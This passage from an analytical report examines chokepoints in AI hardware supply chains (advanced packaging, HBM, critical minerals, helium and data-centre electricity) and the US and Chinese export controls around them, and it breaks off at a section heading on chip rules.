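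Nvidia has done this on the largest scale. Its annual report for the year to January 2025 listed $30.8 billion in commitments to buy components and reserve capacity, and the company had also paid some suppliers in advance. According to the research firm TrendForce, in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia saw the shortage coming and secured wafers, packaging and HBM before its competitors. Google also had strong demand for its chips, but it was slower to secure key components and could not grow as fast as it wanted.

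Most AI developers never deal with TSMC or SK Hynix. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing power from cloud companies, which buy accelerators from Nvidia or design their own. A developer's access to accelerators therefore depends on how much packaging capacity and memory its suppliers booked a year or more earlier. Even a new developer with plenty of money can find that its cloud provider has no accelerators available to rent.

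Customers' shares of TSMC's advanced capacity can change. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's most advanced resources but that Amazon's chip unit has recently gained capacity. According to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026), Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall. DIGITIMES puts the combined 2027 demand of Broadcom and MediaTek, which help Google build its TPUs, at 393,000 wafers, nearly as much as the 400,000 it expects Nvidia to add that year. Latecomers may also be able to get capacity by paying more, since TSMC is reportedly considering a 20 percent rise in CoWoS prices and extra charges for customers who want more than their original allocation.

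In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies (*Measured from the feed*, 2026). AI companies could therefore outbid other industries for processor wafers more easily than for packaging or HBM. Making more AI chips requires new packaging lines and memory factories, because phone and laptop makers use little of the existing capacity.

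### Packaging outside TSMC

Intel's alternative to CoWoS, EMIB, replaces the full interposer with small silicon bridges. *Chiplet-Gym* (2024) explains that Intel embeds these bridges in the substrate only where two dies need dense wiring between them. This saves silicon, and the advantage grows with package size. By the geometry used in the table above, a wafer holds only two or three of the 14-reticle packages that TSMC plans for 2028.

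Customers have started to sign up for Intel's EMIB packaging. DIGITIMES expects Amazon to use it for some Trainium 3 chips in the first half of 2027 and Google to use it for a TPU in the first half of 2028. Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel's capacity will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. TSMC is expected to reach 260,000 by the end of 2028, so Intel would still be a distant second. Samsung can make the processor, the memory and the package itself, but it first needs more outside orders for advanced processors.

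Specialist assembly firms are taking TSMC's overflow. DIGITIMES expects Taiwan's ASE to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month of similar packaging by the end of 2027, and America's Amkor 20,000. Much of this capacity will go to server processors from AMD and Nvidia, freeing capacity at TSMC for accelerators. TSMC has also hired GlobalFoundries to make interposers in the United States under a five-year, $2 billion contract. Output is due to increase in the first half of 2028.

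Equipment for new packaging lines takes seven or eight months to arrive, far less time than a leading-edge chip factory takes to build. Testing may be a harder problem. Blackwell reportedly needs three to four times as long on test machines as its predecessor, and Rubin, Blackwell's successor, could need up to seven times as long. Even so, the packaging shortage will probably ease before the memory shortage does, perhaps in 2028.

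TSMC's dominance should erode more slowly. If its share fell from 90 to 86 percent, a cutoff would multiply costs by 7 instead of 10, according to Clayton and colleagues' formula with an elasticity of 2. That would still be a severe dependence, and it is also a dependence on Taiwan, where TSMC does all its advanced packaging for now. TSMC has to fly wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan before they can become accelerators. Until it opens packaging lines in Arizona, its factory there offers little protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

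### Chips that do without HBM

Cerebras, an American company, avoids both HBM and joining separate dies by turning a whole wafer into one processor. Its current design has 44 GB of memory on the silicon, with a bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That is more than 2,600 times Blackwell's bandwidth. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a deal worth over $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity through 2028, mainly to give users fast answers.

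But on-chip memory takes up a lot of space. A whole Cerebras wafer stores less than a quarter as much data as one Blackwell package, and the 70 GB model in the earlier example would need two wafers to fit entirely in on-chip memory. The design suits customers who will pay extra for speed. HBM still has no close substitute for serving large models cheaply to many people. Cerebras also depends on Taiwan, because TSMC makes its wafers.

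### American controls on memory for China

The US government treats HBM as a chokepoint. In December 2024 the Commerce Department began to require licenses, which it would normally refuse, for HBM sales to China. The rule applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, which included every HBM stack then in production. It also covers South Korean products, because the US claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, as it does with chipmaking tools.

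Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling Samsung's HBM in anticipation of the rule. Beijing pressed for relief in the 2025 trade talks, but that November's truce left the control in place. The control has one large gap, because it covers only memory sold on its own. HBM inside a finished accelerator falls under the rules for accelerators, so China also gets the memory in every Nvidia chip that Washington allows it to buy.

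HBM meets Fishman's tests well. Companies from two allied countries make nearly all of it, and China has no good substitute yet. The shortage has also made the control easy to enforce, because SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can sell every stack they make elsewhere. If memory becomes plentiful again, South Korea will have a stronger reason to ask for exemptions. Packaging gives Washington less leverage, since two of the world's leading outsourced assembly firms, JCET and Tongfu, are Chinese.

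China's main hope for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, its largest maker of ordinary memory chips. According to news reports, by late 2025 CXMT had sent samples of HBM3 to customers including Huawei and was aiming for mass production in 2026. SK Hynix began mass production of HBM3 in 2022 and is now shipping HBM4 in quantity, so CXMT is roughly four years and two generations behind. Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design.

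Samples are weak evidence of yield, and high yield is hard to achieve in a tall stack because one bad die or joint can ruin the whole stack. But CXMT can print memory dies without EUV machines, as Micron did for years, so it doesn't have to wait for China to build one. It will probably supply usable HBM in quantity before the end of the decade, though most likely a generation or more behind the Korean companies. Chinese accelerators would then be slower than the best foreign ones, but a cutoff could no longer stop their production.

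## Refined minerals and industrial gases

China has chokepoints of its own at the upstream end of the chain, and it has used them repeatedly since 2023. Its strongest position is in gallium, a metal that nobody mines directly. Bauxite, the ore of aluminum, contains about 50 parts of gallium per million. When a refinery dissolves bauxite to make alumina, the powder from which smelters produce aluminum, some of the gallium dissolves too, and a plant with the right equipment can recover it from the liquid. China made 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, and Japan and Russia made the rest, about 9,000 kg, according to Schnebele's *Gallium* (2026), part of an annual minerals survey by the US Geological Survey (USGS).

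The market is tiny. American companies used about 19,000 kg in 2025, which cost roughly $11 million at the average import price of $580 a kilogram. Stockpiling a year's supply would have protected them against a shortage at little cost, but they held only 3,400 kg at the end of the year, enough for about nine weeks.

### Where these materials enter AI hardware

Gallium is used in the equipment around an accelerator's silicon processor, so losing gallium would not directly stop production of the processor. Gallium nitride chips convert electricity in some server power supplies, and gallium arsenide lasers send data over short optical links. Silicon can replace gallium in many power supplies, with some loss of efficiency. Indium phosphide can replace gallium arsenide in some lasers, but China has also required export licenses for indium phosphide since February 2025.

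Germanium goes into optical fiber. Rare-earth magnets drive the motors in hard drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines, and coatings of yttrium, another rare earth, protect the chambers where factories etch wafers. Graphite has a less direct role, mainly in data centers' backup batteries. Tungsten is the most closely tied to the processor, because chipmakers use it for tiny vertical connections inside the chip. China produces 79 percent of the world's tungsten.

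A mineral cutoff would therefore probably slow the building and equipping of data centers before it stopped accelerator production. But chipmakers depend on China for more than metals. In World Journal's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場*, the historian Chris Miller points out that circuit boards, the optical parts in AI servers, and gases for Taiwan's chip factories also pass through Chinese supply chains.

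### Concentration at the refinery

Akimitsu calculates the HHI by country for three stages of each mineral's supply: the known reserves in the ground, mining, and refining.

| Mineral | Reserves | Mining | Refining | China's share of refining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | 1,833 | 6,114 | 8,649 | 93% |
| Rare earths | 3,394 | 5,054 | 8,100 | 90% |
| Cobalt | 2,815 | 5,562 | 6,241 | 79% |
| Copper | 745 | 1,206 | 2,584 | 48% |

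In every case, refining is more concentrated than reserves. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. It has barely 1 percent of cobalt reserves but refines most of the world's cobalt. Gallium has no reserve figure because it occurs wherever bauxite does. Akimitsu concludes that investment created this concentration and that investment elsewhere could reverse it.

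That conclusion is well supported for graphite and gallium but less so for rare earths. China holds about half of the known rare-earth reserves, but that total combines 17 metals. The heavy rare earths, such as the dysprosium and terbium in high-performance magnets, are much scarcer than the light ones, so a country with large reserves may have little of what magnet makers need. Reserves also include only what companies could profitably extract at current prices, and a country that has explored and built more tends to report larger reserves.

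Refineries outside China closed because they could not compete with cheaper Chinese metal. Kazakhstan stopped producing primary gallium in 2013, Hungary in 2015 and Germany in 2016. Rare earths are harder to refine because they are chemically similar to one another. Plants separate them by passing them through solvents in hundreds of steps, which uses a lot of energy and causes a lot of pollution. China has had decades to learn how to do this cheaply, and for much of that time its environmental rules were looser than those of its competitors.

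### From licenses to a ban

China's Commerce Ministry imposed its controls in stages, mostly in response to American tariffs or chip restrictions. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Introduced | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licenses for gallium and germanium exports to any country | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
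| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licenses for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | In force |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, including some foreign-made goods | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

The October 2025 rules, which went furthest, would have required foreign companies to get a Chinese license to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value. China would have reviewed applications involving the most advanced chips case by case. These requirements resembled the US foreign direct product rule. This part of the Chinese rules was due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but the two governments agreed a truce first.

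### Prices, stoppages and detours

Gallium became more expensive as soon as China required licenses. Exporters had to name a final user for each shipment, so traders outside China struggled to rebuild their stocks. The price inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). After the ban, the average price of American imports rose from $439 in 2024 to $580 in 2025.

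American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, from 11,000 to 25,000 kg, even though China's ban on exports to the United States was in force for about ten months of that year. Japan and Russia together made only 9,000 kg, so most of the imports must have come from Chinese metal, recycled scrap or old stocks. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Some of the extra metal probably went into stockpiles, because imports exceeded what American companies said they used.

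Official trade figures can also hide where a material comes from. The United States imports rare-earth compounds and metals from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia, but USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) traces these back to raw materials from Australia, China and elsewhere. A Chinese ban that covered only direct shipments would miss this trade, though the October rules would have covered part of it.

China's rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 hit harder because they applied to every country and officials were slow to issue licenses. Chinese magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for about a week that month because it could not get enough magnets. Carmakers were especially vulnerable because they keep few parts in stock. The price of yttrium in Europe rose by as much as 4,400 percent in 2025, according to the IMF working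 paper *Macroeconomic Effects of Rare Earths Supply Chain Disruptions* (Bogmans, Jerez-Osses and colleagues, 2026). Magnet exports recovered after June and were soon growing at double-digit annual rates.

### What China gained

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed the truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, 2025. China suspended the October controls for a year and, soon afterwards, the ban on gallium and germanium. In return, Trump cut the tariff he had imposed over fentanyl from 20 to 10 percent, which left the total tariff on Chinese goods at about 47 percent. The United States also suspended new port fees on Chinese ships and a recent extension of its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*.

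The suspended export controls are probably the best evidence that the chokepoint worked. Washington announced the extension in late September and put it on hold by the end of October. It's less clear how much of the tariff cut was due to rare earths. China had also stopped buying American soybeans, and Tobin Marcus of Wolfe Research credits both measures in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea*. China did not win access to the most advanced American chips.

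Later meetings extended the truce to January 10, 2027. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese use of AI chips in overseas data centers, but they did not extend the truce further. Five days later, China prolonged its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban by two months, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Washington then announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) quotes Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, who stresses that China has kept its general licensing system. Beijing can therefore slow shipments without announcing anything, and because it extended the suspension by only two months, the ban could soon return.

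### How lopsided the damage would be

Fishman's comparison of China's export earnings with American losses relies on the USGS estimate that losing 30 percent of neodymium supplies would cost 2.2 percent of GDP. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the calculation by Bogmans and colleagues that the parts of American industry that directly depend on rare earths produced $155 billion of value in 2017, or 0.8 percent of GDP. If 30 percent of that production stopped, the direct loss would be 0.24 percent of GDP. To reach 2.2 percent, the damage would have to grow about ninefold as it spread to other industries, or far more of the economy would have to depend on neodymium alone.

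Bogmans and colleagues model a much larger shock, in which a country loses 80 percent of its rare earths and magnets. If companies can find few substitutes, as is likely in the first year, the United States loses 1.5 percent of GDP, or more than $400 billion. That is over 100 times the $3.4 billion that China earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. But after more than five years, when companies have had time to adapt, the average loss across the six countries in the model is 0.006 percent of GDP. At that rate, the United States would lose less than $2 billion a year, which is below China's export earnings.

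Estimates for narrower shocks are much smaller. *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (Nassar, Shojaeddini and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a complete Chinese cutoff of gallium and germanium would cost $3.4 billion, with a range of $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion. Makers of semiconductor devices would bear over 40 percent of the cost. Analysts at the bank Macquarie estimate that curbs on gallium and four rare earths other than neodymium would cost the United States more than $1 billion a year, as *China's critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP* reports.

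Even these lower figures may be too high if minerals can reach the United States through other countries. USGS's *Methodology and Technical Input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (2025) assumes that a country imposing a ban can also stop others from re-exporting its minerals to the United States, but China did not prevent such re-exports of gallium in 2025. On the other hand, economy-wide models can miss a shortage at one factory that delays production at many others.

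Rare earths still pass Fishman's test of asymmetry, but probably by a much smaller margin than his comparison suggests. China's leverage is greatest in the first months of a cutoff, before buyers can redesign their products or find other suppliers. That early leverage may be enough, because a government with idle car factories cannot wait five years.

### Helium and the Strait of Hormuz

Chip factories can lose an input even when nobody is trying to cut them off. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz in the first days of the war that began in February 2026, mainly by hitting a few ships with cheap drones and missiles. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the strait, as does helium from Qatar, which in recent years has produced roughly a third of the world's supply.

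Chipmakers use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks in vacuum equipment. Qatar separates it from natural gas while liquefying the gas for export, so when gas production stops, helium production stops too, however much chipmakers offer to pay. Helium is also hard to stockpile because it travels as an extremely cold liquid, which starts to boil away after several weeks in a container.

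Iran was trying to put pressure on the energy market and could not choose which chip factories ran short of helium, so for chipmakers helium was a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint. The shock does not seem to have severely disrupted memory production. SK Hynix's revenue rose sharply in 2026, even though South Korea has relied heavily on Qatari helium. However, high memory prices could have raised revenue despite a modest loss of output.

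### Building refineries elsewhere

Gallium is probably the easiest of these dependencies to end. A new source needs only recovery equipment at an existing alumina plant, not a new mine or refinery. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost none of the gallium in it, according to Akimitsu. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea.

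AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* highlights the gallium project at Alcoa's Wagerup refinery in Western Australia. The White House said in October 2025 that the United States would invest in a Western Australian plant with a capacity of 100,000 kg of gallium a year. That is about five times American consumption, and at full output the plant would cut China's share of world production from 99 to about 89 percent. Under Clayton and colleagues' formula, with an elasticity of 2, the cost multiple from losing Chinese supplies would fall from 100 to about 9. Projects inside the United States are much less advanced. In November 2025 the Pentagon awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste, and the Department of Energy has offered up to $6 million for research.

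New gallium plants may struggle to survive because Chinese producers could flood the market. China can produce 1.6 million kg of gallium a year but made only 900,000 kg in 2025, and the unused capacity is about 37 times what the United States consumes in a year. Governments can protect new plants by guaranteeing a minimum price or promising to buy their output. Such a guarantee would cost little for gallium, since paying twice the 2025 price for everything American companies use would add $11 million a year.

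Rare earths will take longer and cost far more. New separation and refining capacity requires billions of dollars, years of regulatory approval and scarce expertise. Econofact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* estimates that the United States will need a decade or more to build its own processing industry. The country already mines 13 percent of the world's rare earths at a single site in California. In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed the mine's owner, MP Materials, a minimum price for ten years and agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory due to open in 2028. Washington is also working with allies through a program called Pax Silica. American officials believe these investments are reducing dependence on China, but Miller says most analysts are skeptical.

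Manufacturers can also use less rare-earth material. Foreign companies did so after China restricted exports in 2010, and the quantity in each product is now nearly 30 percent lower. The US Department of Energy estimates that if prices doubled, manufacturers would cut the heavy rare earths in some magnets by about 43 percent. Replacing rare earths altogether is much harder, because ferrite magnets, which contain none, are only about a tenth as strong. Mining of light rare earths has already spread beyond China, whose share fell from 97 percent in 2010 to 58 percent in 2024. Refining will probably follow slowly, with heavy rare earths last, and China will likely still be able to cause serious shortages of them in the early 2030s.

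## Electricity for data centers

Every country generates electricity, so no government can cut off the world's supply as China can with gallium. But accelerators need power, and in parts of the United States developers now wait longer to connect a new data center to the grid than to get its chips.

### From gigawatts to accelerators

Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators at about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the rack's other equipment. Cooling, power conversion and the network between racks add perhaps 20 percent, which brings the total to 2 kilowatts per accelerator. A one-gigawatt site can therefore run about 500,000 accelerators. As a rough check, Elon Musk's xAI wanted 150 megawatts for the 100,000 older Nvidia chips at its first site in Memphis, or 1.5 kilowatts each.

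A one-gigawatt site would use 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year at full load, but few sites run at full load all year. The world's data centers have a capacity of about 120 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. At full load, they would use 1,051 TWh a year. They used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy markets. Part of the difference is that some of that capacity opened only in 2026, but operators also tend to ask for larger connections than they need at first and fill their buildings gradually.

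Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* reports that the world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025. Data centers used 485 TWh, or about 1.5 percent of that. In April 2026 the IEA expected data centers to use 950 TWh in 2030. Its November forecast was 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities responsible for about three-quarters of the growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The IEA says it would expect faster growth if packaging, memory and power equipment were less scarce.

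Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, an accelerator drawing 2 kilowatts costs about $1,400 a year to power. If the accelerator costs $30,000 and lasts five years, each idle year wastes $6,000. A developer would therefore rather pay several times the normal price for electricity than wait a year for cheaper power from the grid.

### How a new site gets power

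A large data center typically goes through these steps:

1. The utility or grid operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new load. This can take months, or much longer if many requests arrive at once.
2. The project waits in a queue, because what the grid can offer it depends on which of the projects ahead of it go forward.
3. If the existing lines are too weak, the utility builds new ones. The IEA estimated in April 2025 that a transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.
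4. The utility or developer buys transformers, which step the high voltage of the transmission line down to a level the site can use. Waiting times had doubled in three years, and in mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average for large transformers at 128 weeks.
5. If the region is short of generation, somebody has to build a power plant. New gas turbines take several years to arrive, and the IEA warned that some gas plants might not open until after 2030.

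Some of these steps can run at the same time, so the whole process usually takes less time than the sum of its steps. A site near a strong line or an existing power plant may not need the third step, which is often the longest.

In American grids, power plants typically wait about five years in a queue for permission to feed electricity into the grid, while data centers, factories and other large users wait in a separate queue for permission to draw it. A data center that reaches the front of its queue can still be delayed if the plants that would supply it are waiting in theirs. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states, has this problem. Its auction to secure generating capacity for 2027/28 fell 6,600 megawatts short of what it needs for reliability, according to Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026).

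Both queues contain many projects that nobody will build. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, only about 14 percent of the generating capacity that joined American queues between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023. The queue of large users in Texas looks even less realistic. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that it stands at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers, while the state's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts. Those data centers would have three and a half times the capacity of all the data centers now running in the world. At 2 kilowatts per accelerator, they could hold about 213 million accelerators, or eight years of global production at the rate DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027.

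Developers inflate the queue by requesting power for one project in several places and building wherever they are approved first. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, is meant to discourage this by requiring applicants to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests in the state and pay for most of the grid upgrades they need. Under draft rules, a developer that withdraws a project of 75 megawatts or more would forfeit most of its deposit.

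Even without the phantom projects, power may be scarcer than chips for a while. The 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES forecasts for 2027 would need roughly 26 to 52 gigawatts, depending on how many are smaller chips that draw about a kilowatt. The IEA's forecast implies that AI data centers will add only about 22 gigawatts a year through 2030. Retiring older chips would free some power, and either forecast could be wrong, but the two forecasts together suggest that there would not be enough power for all the new accelerators.

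### Turbines and transformers

GE Vernova of the United States, Siemens Energy of Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries of Japan dominate the market for large gas turbines. They supply about two-thirds of the capacity in gas plants under construction worldwide, according to a 2025 count by the research group Global Energy Monitor. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. That December, GE Vernova expected to end the year with orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, which would take four years to fill at the 20 gigawatts a year it planned to reach in mid-2026. It aims for 24 gigawatts a year by 2028. The manufacturers have been cautious about expanding because in the early 2000s they built factories for an American gas boom that soon collapsed.

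Transformers come from many more companies, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, South Korea's HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung, and several large Chinese firms. The United States imports about four-fifths of its large transformers but does not depend on any one country for them. China has more influence over the materials and components in power electronics, some of which come from only a few producers.

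### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators to audit every data center trying to connect to the state's main grid and to approve no more until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that ERCOT, the grid operator, also postponed "Batch Zero", its first attempt to study many large projects together and divide the available power among them. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the same projects.

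Texas Gov. Abbott's order to pause data center approvals exposed about 300 large data centers to possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). The queue held more than 1,800 projects of all kinds. The order did not apply to areas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso, or to sites that generate all their own power.

Abbott's order did not define what a project had to do to pass. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* warns that regulators could therefore treat two similar projects differently without explaining why. The threat of refusal got developers to answer questions. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* notes that only 28 of 377 data center companies had replied to an earlier state survey on water and power. By December 3, 95 percent of the projects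 in the audit had responded, but only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

The pause became an election issue. Abbott lost on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter laws. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, before ERCOT published its findings, which were due on December 10. The first data center permit after the freeze apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project at its Starbase site (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, so developers may have little time to get permits.

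It's too early to say how much the pause reduced computing capacity in Texas. Construction continued at sites that already had power. Kern reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus by September, with a combined capacity that Epoch AI puts at 618 megawatts. A longer pause would mainly affect sites due to open in 2028 or later.

### Generating power on site

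Developers who cannot get a grid connection soon enough can build their own power plants. xAI did this at Colossus, its first Memphis data center, which opened in 2024. The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the 150 megawatts xAI wanted, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, said that aerial images showed 35 turbines, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The county health department approved those 15 in July, about a year after the data center opened.

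For Colossus 2, xAI put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different regulator decides on permits. A developer that generates its own power can avoid a long grid queue and, to some extent, choose its regulator. But it still needs an air permit, a gas supply and turbines, and its neighbors may sue.

On-site generation also requires spare capacity, because turbines break down and need maintenance, and the load in an AI data center can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. The IEA calculates that a site needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand, or 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of gas plants for a one-gigawatt data center. Operators are adding batteries to absorb the fastest swings.

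TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that by August 2026 American developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of gas plants linked to data centers, nearly as much gas capacity as the European Union has. Most will probably not open soon. Satellite tracking by the International Energy Agency (IEA) in early 2026 found that only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centers worldwide by 2030, at most about a quarter of the new capacity it forecasts. It also doubts that building on site is faster for the industry as a whole, because every developer who leaves the queue for a grid connection joins the queue for turbines.

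### Federal rules for large users

In the United States, states mostly decide how customers connect to the grid, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees transmission between states. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed that FERC set rules for connecting users above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission system, but FERC has so far moved more cautiously.

In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to offer new services for data centers beside power plants. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes three. While it waits for grid upgrades, a data center can draw whatever power the grid can spare. It can also contract for a fixed number of megawatts and never exceed them, or accept a permanent contract that lets the grid operator cut it off. In each case, the grid operator only has to plan for less than the site's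 full demand.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large users are adequate or to propose new ones. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) suggests that the PJM order may become the model for the others. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that the June orders did less than the Trump administration wanted. The orders do not cover ERCOT, which is mostly outside FERC's authority because Texas keeps its grid largely separate from its neighbors'.

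PJM then proposed that, in a shortage, it would first cut power to large users that had not brought new generation to match their demand. In October FERC rejected most of the plan because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Data centers in PJM's region therefore still have no settled rule on who loses power first.

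Rules for reducing large users' consumption when demand peaks could matter as much as new power plants. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, and much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if new large users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent. That would be enough for about 38 million accelerators. The estimate covers generating capacity but not local transmission limits, so the real figure is probably lower.

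### Who could refuse

Electricity is mostly a bottleneck rather than a chokepoint. It fails Fishman's first test, which requires one country or a close coalition to have a dominant share. China, the United States and the European Union together have about 80 percent of the world's data center capacity, and each generates its own power. Within the United States, a developer refused power in Texas can try Ohio or build its own plant, though it cannot move a half-finished campus.

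Local regulators do pass the test of asymmetry, because a local government can turn away a data center at far less cost to itself than to the developer. Oracle expects Abilene to collect about $30 million a year from its campus after a tax abatement. That is a lot for the city but very little beside the tens of billions of dollars a large AI data center costs. Refusals would matter more if many places refused at once. New York has a statewide moratorium, and the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted in September 2026 to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. But these governments are responding to their own voters, and nobody coordinates them against a particular company or country.

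Turbine makers come closer to meeting Fishman's first test, because the three leaders are all in allied countries. If those countries withheld two-thirds of world supply, Clayton and colleagues' formula with an elasticity of 2 implies that the cost of the input would triple, which is serious but much less than the twelvefold increase from losing Taiwan's chip factories. Withholding turbines would also do little harm to China, the most likely target, because it is expected to run its AI data centers mainly on coal and renewables. The buyers who most need these turbines are American. For now, the manufacturers' power is commercial, and they use it to choose whose deposits to accept and which customers get the earliest delivery dates.

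### Abundant power in China and the Gulf

Some people in the industry think electricity could give China an advantage that American chip controls cannot offset. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, partly because its power is cheap. Huang has an interest in making this argument, because he wants permission to sell more chips in China, but China did use about 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, two and a half times as much as the United States. Its consumption grew by about 500 TWh that year, more than all the world's data centers used.

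Cheap power can make up for inefficient chips. In 2025 Huawei introduced a system of 384 accelerators that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack but used almost four times as much electricity. By these figures, China would need about 2.3 gigawatts of Huawei systems to match one gigawatt of Nvidia's. Running continuously at full power, they would use 20 TWh a year. China adds that much annual generation in about two weeks.

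But matching that gigawatt would also take about 1.6 million Huawei accelerators in place of 500,000 from Nvidia. Even with enough electricity, China still has to make those processors without EUV machines and find enough high-bandwidth memory for them. The argument from abundant power will become much stronger if Chinese factories overcome those limits, because China could then install new accelerators faster than the United States could connect its own.

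The Gulf states have different advantages: cheap gas and sunlight, plenty of capital, and governments that can approve a large site quickly. Their total generation is small, however. The United Arab Emirates produces roughly 170 TWh a year, and the five-gigawatt AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use about a quarter of that at full load. The Gulf states also still need American permission to import the best chips, and the war with Iran has made the region a riskier place to put them. American companies short of power at home may nevertheless press the US government to allow more chip exports to the Gulf.

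A shortage of electricity also makes efficient chips more valuable. An American developer with a fixed one-gigawatt connection can increase its computing power only by getting more work from each watt, so it has a strong reason to keep buying the most advanced accelerators.

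## American controls on AI chips and rented computing power

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license for anyone to sell the best accelerators to China. The foreign direct product rule extends this requirement to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because every leading-edge factory uses American software and equipment. The chips remain covered after a foreign company builds them into boards or servers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

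### How the rules score a chip

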